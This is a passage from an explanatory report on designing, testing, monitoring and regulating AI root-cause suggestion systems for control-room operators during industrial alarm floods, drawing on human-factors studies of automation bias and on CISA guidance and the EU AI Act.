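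Cresswell and colleagues told volunteers how often the lists contained the right answer. The figures for the prediction sets were about 94%, 92% and 98% on the three tasks, and volunteers chose an answer from the set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time. This suggests people can match their reliance to a stated figure, but every volunteer who saw a list also saw the figure, so the experiment can't show what difference the figure made.

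A graded signal has a few levels, such as a solid marker for strong evidence and an outlined one for weak evidence. In 1988 Robert Sorkin and colleagues tested alerts whose colour or wording depended on how likely a problem was. The alerts could help people divide their attention between two tasks without necessarily adding to the load. In 2014 Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey found that people with graded alerts did better than people with simple on-off ones, both at responding to the alerts and at a simultaneous second task. Both studies were laboratory experiments with simplified tasks.

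Grading suggestions by how likely they are to be right saves attention. Suppose a system makes 100 suggestions, of which 73 are right. If they all look the same, an operator who wants to catch the 27 wrong ones has to check all 100. Now suppose the system marks 60 as strong, of which 57 are right, and 40 as weak, of which 16 are right. An operator who checks only the weak ones makes 40 checks and misses three wrong suggestions. But busy operators may ignore weak suggestions altogether and lose the 16 that are right.

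### Evidence for and against

Showing operators the reasons for a suggestion often doesn't help them spot a wrong one. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, even wrong ones. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided.

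In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants first answered alone, then saw an AI prediction and finally an explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on the study's scale but did not make them more accurate than the prediction alone had. Confidence rose by about the same amount whether the prediction was right or wrong. An operator might also become more certain of a wrong cause after reading a fluent explanation of it.

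Explanations also take time. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how long people took to reconsider an answer after seeing an AI suggestion. Compared with a suggestion alone, people took 1.9 times as long when the important parts of the input were highlighted, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a written explanation. They took about half as long when the suggestion agreed with their first answer, so they may be least likely to notice an error that they and the program share.

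In a flood, the evidence for a suggested cause should be short and easy to check. Highlighting the supporting alarms in the alarm list is probably better than showing a paragraph from a language model, which the operator can read later. The screen should also show evidence against the suggested cause, which a list of supporting alarms leaves out.

This evidence includes any alarm that should have sounded but hasn't. Suppose 95% of floods caused by a clogged strainer include a low-flow alarm within eight minutes, and controller faults never cause one. Before the eight minutes are up, the odds of a clogged strainer against a controller fault are 10 to 30, or one to three. If eight minutes pass without the alarm, the odds fall to 1 × 0.05 to 3 × 1, or one to 60.

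Operators can easily overlook a missing alarm because it leaves no entry in the list. The software should count an alarm as missing only if it is due and nobody has suppressed it, and even then a faulty flow meter could be the reason it is absent. A line such as "low-flow alarm: enabled, not active, due at 6 min" gives the operator the information needed to judge what the absence means, and takes a few seconds to read.

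### A quick check that separates two causes

When two causes remain, the most useful addition may be the name of one reading that would tell them apart. This could also make checking a suggestion easier than diagnosing the flood from the beginning, the condition under which explanations reduced over-reliance in the five studies. The value of a reading depends on how differently the two faults affect it:

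new odds = old odds × P(reading | first cause) / P(reading | second cause)

Suppose the cooling-water flow is visibly falling at this stage in 95% of floods caused by the strainer and 5% of those caused by the controller. If the operator sees the flow falling, the probability of a strainer fault rises from 25% to 86%. If the flow is steady, the probability of a controller fault is 98%. An operator who follows the reading will choose the right cause 95% of the time, compared with 75% for one who always picks the more common cause. Checking the temperature again would not help distinguish the two causes, because it rises in both cases.

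The check also has to be fast enough. Sending a colleague to inspect the strainer would be more conclusive than reading the flow, but it might take ten minutes. For each pair of causes that often look alike, engineers can store a suitable check and how long it takes. If the software has access to the reading a check needs, it should make the comparison itself and show both the reading and the result.

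A stored check can only distinguish between the causes on the list. A burst pipe could also make the flow fall, and an operator told that a falling flow means a clogged strainer might not look for other causes. "Falling: strainer more likely" is safer wording than "falling: strainer".

### Keeping the cause apart from the remedy

If the screen shows "clogged strainer: start the standby pump", an operator can act without judging the cause. Requiring an extra step to see the remedy gives the operator a moment to check the suggestion, but the experiments with pilots and nuclear operators have produced conflicting results on whether this reduces errors.

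Showing recovery steps on the screen can save time. The suggestion panel in the simulated formaldehyde plant also listed a fault's consequences and a shortened set of recovery steps. Amazu and colleagues found that, in the simplest scenario, participants with the panel opened fewer full procedures and brought the plant back to normal sooner. But operators who skip the full procedure miss any warnings that the short version leaves out.

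To save time without committing to a cause, the screen can first show any action that helps under every cause on the list, such as cutting the feed to the overheating reactor. Switching the controller to manual helps only if the controller is faulty, so the screen can show that step only after the operator has chosen a cause. The extra click takes a second or two, which matters little unless the flood leaves only seconds to act. In that case, an interlock is a better safeguard than any suggestion.

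### Before or after the operator's own judgment

Designers can show a suggestion as soon as it is ready or ask the operator for a first judgment before revealing it. Asking first is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis or have to name an alternative first.

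Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 online volunteers pictures of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, volunteers with ordinary explanations repeated its choice in 64% of their answers and found the right ingredient in 8%. When a forcing function made volunteers engage first, they repeated the AI's choice in 48% and found the right ingredient in 27%.

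People without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the same cases, so forced reflection recovered less than half of the loss. Across all questions, the two designs with AI were about equally accurate, at 56% and 57%. Forced reflection must therefore have lowered accuracy by roughly five percentage points when the AI was right. Volunteers who liked a system more tended to do worse when its suggestion was wrong, so operators' preferences are a poor guide to which design is safest.

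A design can reduce over-reliance simply by making people more reluctant to follow any suggestion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment with 290 online volunteers, uses two measures from signal detection theory to separate this reluctance from better judgment. Applied to suggestions, they are:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of right suggestions that people follow, F is the share of wrong ones they follow, and Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means people are better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, and a higher c means they are more reluctant to follow either. Suppose operators with one display follow 90% of right suggestions and 40% of wrong ones, while operators with another follow 70% and 16%. d′ is about 1.5 for both displays, so operators with the second follow fewer wrong suggestions only because they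 are more cautious. That caution is worthwhile if a wrong action can damage the plant, but not if the main danger is acting too late.

Time pressure makes the choice harder. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked 316 online volunteers to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of logical rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half of the volunteers worked with a countdown on the screen that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. The score is 1 for the best medicine and 0.5 for an inferior one:

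| When the advice appeared | Time per puzzle | Over-reliance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countdown, no advice | 86 s | – | 0.66 |
| No countdown, advice at once | 76 s | 41% | 0.77 |
| No countdown, advice after own answer | 79 s | 36% | 0.79 |
| Countdown, no advice | 44 s | – | 0.51 |
| Countdown, advice at once | 41 s | 59% | 0.74 |
| Countdown, advice after own answer | 55 s | 44% | 0.76 |

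The timing of the advice made no clear difference unless there was a countdown. Under the countdown, people who answered before seeing the advice followed bad advice less often, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, about a third more time, and scored almost the same as the others. The over-reliance figures include people who reached the same inferior answer without the AI, so the advice misled people less often than those figures suggest.

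The benefit may depend on how much a person over-relies on the AI. Swaroop and colleagues split volunteers by this tendency. Among the half who over-relied most, answering hard puzzles first raised accuracy under time pressure from 55% to 70%. The other half gained nothing and took longer. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs confirmation.

Answering first has other drawbacks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that each extra point of initial confidence reduced the odds of adopting conflicting advice by about 42%. A confident operator whose first idea is wrong may therefore reject a correct suggestion. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

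In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI advice. The advice generally improved the estimates, but experts abandoned a previously correct judgment after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced experts depended less on the advice, so expertise seems to offer some protection, although estimating a percentage is quite different from diagnosing a fault in a plant.

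These results conflict partly because some of the tasks require more thought than others. The meal task allowed quick guesses, so making people pause changed what they did. The logic puzzles already required careful work, and without a countdown, answering before seeing the suggestion made little difference. An alarm flood combines a hard problem with severe time pressure. If operators had to complete their own diagnosis before seeing the suggestion, it could not save them diagnosis time.

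A plant can avoid most of this delay by asking operators for their own diagnosis before the program's suggestion is ready. A program often needs a dozen alarms before its suggestion is reliable, and operators start to form their own ideas as those alarms arrive. The screen could offer them a few causes and "don't know" as one-click choices. It should never withhold a finished suggestion because the operator hasn't answered. A forced pause is easier to justify before an action that is hard to reverse, such as switching off emergency cooling, provided that delaying the action is safe.

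### When the flood matches nothing known

If the system rejects a flood as novel, it should display a message instead of an empty box. "No known cause fits well" is more accurate than "new fault", because the system sometimes rejects familiar floods by mistake.

The screen should distinguish "no known cause fits well" from two other messages. "Too early to tell" means that a suggestion may follow in a few minutes, and "two causes fit" means that one check may show which is right. When no known cause fits well, the operator should stop waiting for a suggestion and start diagnosing. The most similar past flood should stay off the main screen, since a named cause is likely to attract attention even with a warning beside it.

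Operators might give too much weight to suggestions from a system that often abstains, so a rare suggestion needs its evidence beside it as much as a common one does. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, some volunteers saw advice on only some of the puzzles. Without a countdown, they over-relied on immediate advice more than volunteers who saw it on every puzzle did. This difference disappeared under time pressure, when over-reliance was already high.

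The message should also be silent. At the offshore plant, floods outside the five known types occurred more than twice a day, and sounding a tone for each would add to the alarms.

### Keeping the alarm list in view

A suggestion should not cover or replace the alarm list. The operator needs the list and the trends to find out if the suggestion is wrong. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, people responded to graded alerts most accurately when they could also check the underlying data.

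A panel can draw attention away from the alarms even if it doesn't cover them. In the formaldehyde flood, Amazu and colleagues found that participants with on-screen procedures acknowledged fewer alarms than those with paper ones, which may be because the procedures competed with the alarms for attention on the screen. Participants who also had suggestions acknowledged more alarms than those with on-screen procedures alone. They opened about as many plant displays as participants without suggestions, so the suggestions did not visibly narrow what they looked at.

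The main drawback of keeping everything visible is the screen space it takes. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US particle accelerator laboratory Fermilab, recommends designing for control-room operators first and giving engineers and other users optional layers or separate tools. Applied to suggestions, this means putting similarity scores, long explanations and the full text of past reports on a second page. The main screen then has room for the alarm list, with the alarms that support a suggestion highlighted in their original places. Dimming the others would be risky because one of them may be the first sign that the suggestion is wrong.

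### When the suggestion changes

People tend to give too much weight to the first information they receive, which psychologists call anchoring. A standard measure of how far advice moves someone is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, where 0% means ignoring the advice and 100% means adopting it completely. Suppose an operator has accepted an early suggestion and is 80% sure of a controller fault. The low-flow alarm then sounds, and the program lowers the probability of that fault to 10%. An operator who moves 30% of the way is still 59% sure. The figure is only illustrative, because the research concerned advice from others rather than a system revising its own suggestion, but an unannounced change could easily have too little effect on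 the operator's judgment.

The screen should therefore mark the change, show the new cause, and name the alarm or reading that prompted the change. It should also list any action the operator took because of the old suggestion. If the operator switched the temperature controller to manual, that may need reversing once the strainer turns out to be the problem, because the controller won't automatically limit the temperature while it is in manual.

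Each notice that a suggestion has changed takes the operator's attention from the alarms, so the system should give one only when a different cause becomes the most likely or a recommended action becomes unsafe. Smaller changes in probability can appear without a notice. The old suggestion can stay below the new one for a few minutes, marked as replaced, so that an operator who looked away can see what changed.

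### A worked screen

Suppose the overheating reactor's high-temperature alarm sounded three minutes ago, followed by its high-pressure alarm. The suggestion system reads only the alarm log, which contains 40 past floods that began this way and have confirmed causes. The middle column shows what the panel beside the alarm list could look like. The last column shows the same panel for a burst cooling-water pipe, a fault the plant has never recorded.

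| Part of the screen | Two plausible causes | Novel flood |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Two known causes fit. | No known cause fits well. Diagnose from alarms and trends. |
| Causes | Temperature controller fault: 30 of 40 similar floods. Clogged cooling-water strainer: 10 of 40. Another cause is possible. | None shown. |
| Quick check | Cooling-water flow, normally 100 t/h. Steady: controller more likely. Falling: strainer more likely. | Compare cooling-water pressure with the gauge in the field. |
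| Evidence to watch | Low-flow alarm: enabled, not active. With a clogged strainer, due at 6 min. | Unusual alarms: high sump level (never in a past flood), low cooling-water pressure (in 2 of 200). |
| Time left | About 9 min to the pressure interlock at the present rate. | About 9 min to the pressure interlock at the present rate. |
| First action | Helps with both causes: reduce the feed. | Open the general procedure for high reactor temperature. |
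| Alarm list | Complete, in order of arrival, with the temperature and pressure alarms highlighted. | Complete, in order of arrival, with the two unusual alarms highlighted. |

The status, causes and quick check in the middle column total about 40 words and take roughly ten seconds to read. In the Shandong flood, one more alarm would have arrived in that time. The time left comes from the pressure measurement, so showing it requires a link to the control system, even though the diagnosis uses only alarms.

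The remedies for the two causes are on a second page, which opens when the operator selects a cause. If the operator selects the controller and switches it to manual at four minutes, and the low-flow alarm sounds at six, the status line changes to "Changed: clogged strainer now more likely, because cooling-water flow is low". The display also shows "Controller in manual since 4 min: review" below the status line.

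In the novel flood, no particular action is certain to help, so the panel links to a procedure that engineers wrote for the symptom, whatever its cause. The field gauge gives the operator a reading that doesn't depend on the control system's sensor. If the gauge also shows low pressure, the two unusual alarms together suggest a leak in the cooling system, and the operator can send someone to look for it.

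## Testing a system before and after it enters the control room

Before operators see a system's suggestions, a plant can test it by replaying recorded floods and comparing them with the causes that maintenance staff confirmed. Most published accuracy figures come from easier tests, in which researchers simulated the floods, shuffled them or chose them because they recurred.

### Splitting the log

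The test should imitate how the plant will use the system, by training on floods up to a certain date and testing on later ones. Everything the program derives from the log, including its groups, alarm weights and thresholds, must use only data up to that date. If a language model retrieves incident reports, engineers must also remove every report written after that date, because a report about a test flood would reveal the flood's cause.

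Randomly splitting data can leak information about the test set into training. Langstrand and colleagues cut their simulator data into 120-sample pieces, each about 40 seconds long, and shuffled them before dividing them into training and test sets, so the program could train on the moments just before and after the ones it was tested on. Their trial on a running simulator with inserted faults was a stronger test, because the program had to handle new runs as they happened.

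If engineers split the data by date, the only new causes they can test are those that first appeared in the test period. To test more, they can remove one known cause at a time from the training data and check whether the system still names a cause for floods with the removed cause. They have to remove every flood with that root cause, even if the program sorted the floods into several classes, and delete the matching cases from any collection the system searches. General manuals can stay, since they would also be available during a real flood with a new cause.

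If engineers tune the rejection threshold on the same held-out causes that they use for the final score, the score will be too high. They can avoid this by tuning it on some held-out causes and testing it on others. The same method works for combinations of faults, operating modes and faulty sensors.

### What to report

A system can have high overall accuracy and still make the errors that matter most. Langstrand and colleagues' simulator had about 750 alarm signals, nearly all off at any time. In their simulated coolant leak, which set off 105 alarms, a program that predicted "off" for every signal would have missed every alarm but still been correct for about 86% of the signals.

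Suggestion systems have a similar problem. These are invented results for two systems, each tested on 170 floods with known causes and 30 novel ones:

| Result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Known flood, right cause | 150 | 145 |
| Known flood, wrong cause | 8 | 2 |
| Known flood, no cause offered | 12 | 23 |
| Novel flood, no cause offered | 24 | 29 |
| Novel flood, wrong cause | 6 | 1 |
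| Overall accuracy | 87% | 87% |

System A gives a wrong cause 14 times and system B 3 times. A buyer who saw only the overall accuracy would think the two systems equal, even though A misleads the operator in 20% of novel floods and B in about 3%.

Results for the first minutes of a flood need a separate table. Engineers can replay each flood at its original speed and score what the screen would have shown after one, two and five minutes, and after ten if the plant was still running.

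### How little a perfect score can prove

If a system misleads the operator in a share q of novel floods, the chance that it makes no such error in n independent floods is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system makes no wrong suggestions in 30 novel floods, its true error rate could still be as high as 9.5%, the one-sided 95% confidence limit. With one wrong suggestion in the 30, the limit rises to about 15%. To bring it down to 1%, a plant would need 299 novel floods without an error.

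The floods also have to be independent, and simulated ones often are not. Suppose the 30 test floods are ten variations each of a pipe leak, a power failure and a jammed compressor. The system may do well on all 30 because those three causes are easy to recognise as new. The test covers only three new causes, so the same formula gives a limit of 63%. A developer with time for 30 runs will learn more from 30 different causes than from variations of a few.

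### Simulator trials with planted errors

A replay cannot show what operators will do with the suggestions, so a plant also needs to test its own crews on a training simulator. It should compare operators using the system, operators alone and the system alone on the same faults. Comparing operators with and without the system shows whether it helps them. Comparing operators using the system with the system alone shows whether they correct its mistakes or add new ones, as online volunteers did in one of the tasks that Cresswell and colleagues set.

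Each crew can handle some faults with suggestions and different ones without, so that differences in skill between crews largely cancel out. Half the crews should start with suggestions and the other half without. The trial should score the actions taken, the time left before the interlock trips and the state of the plant at the end, not how often crews agree with the system.

Some of the suggestions have to be wrong on purpose. The best ones to plant are mistakes the system made in the replay tests, since invented mistakes may be easier to spot. The organisers should tell crews beforehand that the system can be wrong, but not when. Planted errors also have to be rare. If every fourth suggestion is wrong, crews will soon check everything, which they would not do in a control room after a year of good advice. Manzey and colleagues dealt with this by planting their error after 18 correct diagnoses.

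A crew that has caught one planted error will look for the next, so each crew gives only one unbiased result. In Manzey's experiment, 43% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis. If crews followed wrong suggestions at that rate, a trial with 12 crews would almost certainly include at least one that did. But if none of the 12 did, the true rate could still be as high as 22%. A plant with few crews could pool its results with sister plants that use the same system and similar displays.

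The trial should also include novel faults for which the system correctly offers no cause, and one run in which it stops working halfway through a flood. Operators who wait for a suggestion and don't get one may do worse than operators who weren't expecting any.

### Running the system unseen

The next step is to connect the system to the live alarms but hide its output from the operators. The system records each suggestion with the time, and engineers later compare the record with the confirmed causes. The people who confirm the causes should not see the suggestions until they have done so.

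*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight other agencies from seven countries, recommends a similar order. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The document advises plants to test first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in production. The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant network sends data to the AI system without giving it standing access to the network. Running the system unseen requires only a one-way copy of the alarms.

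Running the system live reveals problems that don't show up in a cleaned-up log, such as late time stamps, missing signals and slow answers. It also gives a realistic count of novel floods. At the rates recorded at the offshore plant in Lucke and colleagues' study, three months would bring about 200 floods outside the five recurring types but only 19 within them. If the system named no false cause in those 200, its error rate on such floods would probably be below 1.5%, but 19 recurring floods would be too few to give a good estimate of how often it finds the right cause.

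Nobody acts on the hidden suggestions, so this stage can't show whether they would have helped. A severe upset is also unlikely to occur within the three months.

### Monitoring and retraining

Once operators can see the suggestions, counting confirmed errors is necessary but slow. Suppose 3% of suggestions are normally wrong, staff check 40 suggestions a year against confirmed causes, and engineers investigate if four or more of those were wrong. If the error rate rose to 10%, a year of checks would trigger an investigation only 58% of the time.

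Plants therefore need quicker signs of trouble. Engineers can track changes in how often the system rejects a flood and how many alarms it has no training data for. They can also replay a fixed set of confirmed floods every week. If an answer changes, something in the software has changed, but this test can't prove that the system still suits the plant.

CISA and its partners recommend logging the system's inputs and outputs, and comparing how common its false positives and true positives are. They also want log entries made by the AI to be distinguishable from those made by people and other machines. An investigator could then tell whether the operator or the system entered a cause in the shift notes.

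After any change to an alarm limit, a pipe or a standby pump, engineers should check the causes and remedies that depend on it. The system can withhold the affected suggestions until they have done so. Before replacing the old version with a retrained one, engineers should run both on the same floods and look at each flood that only the old version got right, because the retrained version can be more accurate on average and still make new errors. They should then repeat the tests with held-out causes, since adding a class can change which novel floods the system accepts.

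A language model that runs on a supplier's computers can change even if nothing at the plant does, so the contract should fix the version and require the supplier to notify the plant of any replacement. CISA and its partners also recommend that suppliers disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, and that contracts state when operators can disable AI features.

### When to switch it off

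A plant should decide what would make it stop using a system before the first alarm flood, because once it has paid for the system it will be inclined to excuse the errors. The guidance by CISA and its partners calls for thresholds at which a plant returns to systems without AI, but gives no figures.

Reasonable triggers for switching off a suggestion system include a delayed alarm feed, a suspected intrusion, an unreviewed plant modification, and any suggestion that would have disabled protection while the plant needed it. One such suggestion is enough, even if average accuracy is still excellent. The shift supervisor should be able to switch the system off without asking anyone, and engineers should have to find the fault before switching it back on.

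The screen has to show when the system is off, and crews need regular practice without it. CISA and its partners warn that relying on AI can erode manual skills, and suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other sources, such as separate sensors or their own senses.

### Alarm and safety standards

The alarm standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 cover an alarm system from design through operation and later changes. They set no minimum accuracy for machine-learned suggestions, but two of their requirements directly affect such suggestions. A plant has to define the operator's response to each alarm, and a suggested remedy that contradicts this response gives the operator conflicting instructions, so engineers should resolve these conflicts before installation. The plant also has to review and record changes to its alarms, and it can include the suggestion system in the same review.

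Functional-safety standards, chiefly IEC 61511 in the process industries, cover interlocks. IEC 61511 requires enough separation between the ordinary control system and the safety system that a failure in the control system does not compromise the safety system. A suggestion system should therefore be unable to change an interlock's limits or bypass it, and the interlock must work whether the suggestion is right, wrong or missing.

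Some plants count an operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection and assume that it will succeed in, say, nine cases out of ten. If a wrong suggestion makes the response less likely to succeed, the safety calculation no longer holds, even though the suggestions are kept separate from the interlock. Simulator trials that include deliberately wrong suggestions can help check the assumption.

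The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary. Its firmest statement on language models is that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. A suggestion system leaves the decision to the operator, but an operator who has ten seconds to read a suggestion and act during a fast flood may follow it without checking it.

### Nuclear regulators

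Nuclear regulators have so far relied mainly on existing rules. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that a review found the US regulator's rules flexible enough for many new uses of AI, although the agency was considering more concise requirements. Nuclear Engineering International describes a review that found the regulator's guides on safety-related software adequate for AI, though additional guidance might be needed.

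*Guidelines cover AI use in the nuclear sector* (Himmelstein, 2024) reports on a joint paper by the US, British and Canadian regulators that offers high-level principles. MeriTalk, a technology news outlet, says the paper's recommendations include continuous monitoring, a modular approach, data integrity and clear documentation. The NRC was still discussing regulatory and technical questions about AI at a public workshop on 15 September 2026. A nuclear operator that wants to install a suggestion system should therefore expect to justify it under the existing rules for software, training and control-room design.

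### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems. One high-risk category covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. Power stations can fall under electricity supply, but oil refining and chemical production are not on the list.

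The European Commission's draft guidelines narrow the category further. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the category applies only where a government has designated the company as a "critical entity", so the same software could be high-risk at one power station and not at another. A refinery's system could still count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, but a separate advisory program will seldom be part of such a product.

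A tool described as "advisory" can still be a safety component under the EU's definition, which changed in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers any component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. It excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

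A root-cause system could fit either of two draft examples from the Commission, only one of which is classed as high-risk. The Commission's page *Critical Infrastructure* classes as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in an electricity grid to support decisions about critical functions such as shutdown. It does not class as high-risk a system that warns a grid control centre of coming outages, on the grounds that the warning only adds to the operator's options and is not essential for safe operation.

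A tool that a power station installs to help operators prevent dangerous upsets probably counts as a safety component. One meant only to reduce lost production probably counts only if a wrong suggestion could endanger people, which is possible whenever the tool recommends actions on hazardous equipment. This reading is uncertain because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and the Commission published them in May, before the new definition became law. Jones Day expects the final version before the high-risk duties apply (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

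Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. People must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when it gives recommendations. The 2026 changes did not alter this article. An on-screen warning may not be enough, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. A simulator trial with planted errors would be much better evidence that the oversight works.

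The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for the critical-infrastructure category and 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. McCann FitzGerald notes that critical-infrastructure systems in use before 2 December 2027 stay outside these duties unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A plant that installs a system before the December 2027 date should ask its supplier whether retraining on new floods would count as a significant change, since this isn't obvious.

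Companies that use AI systems, at refineries as well as power stations, must already take measures to help their staff understand them, though the amended law does not require any particular level of knowledge. For control-room operators, those measures could include showing them the new kinds of alarm flood that the system misdiagnosed in testing.
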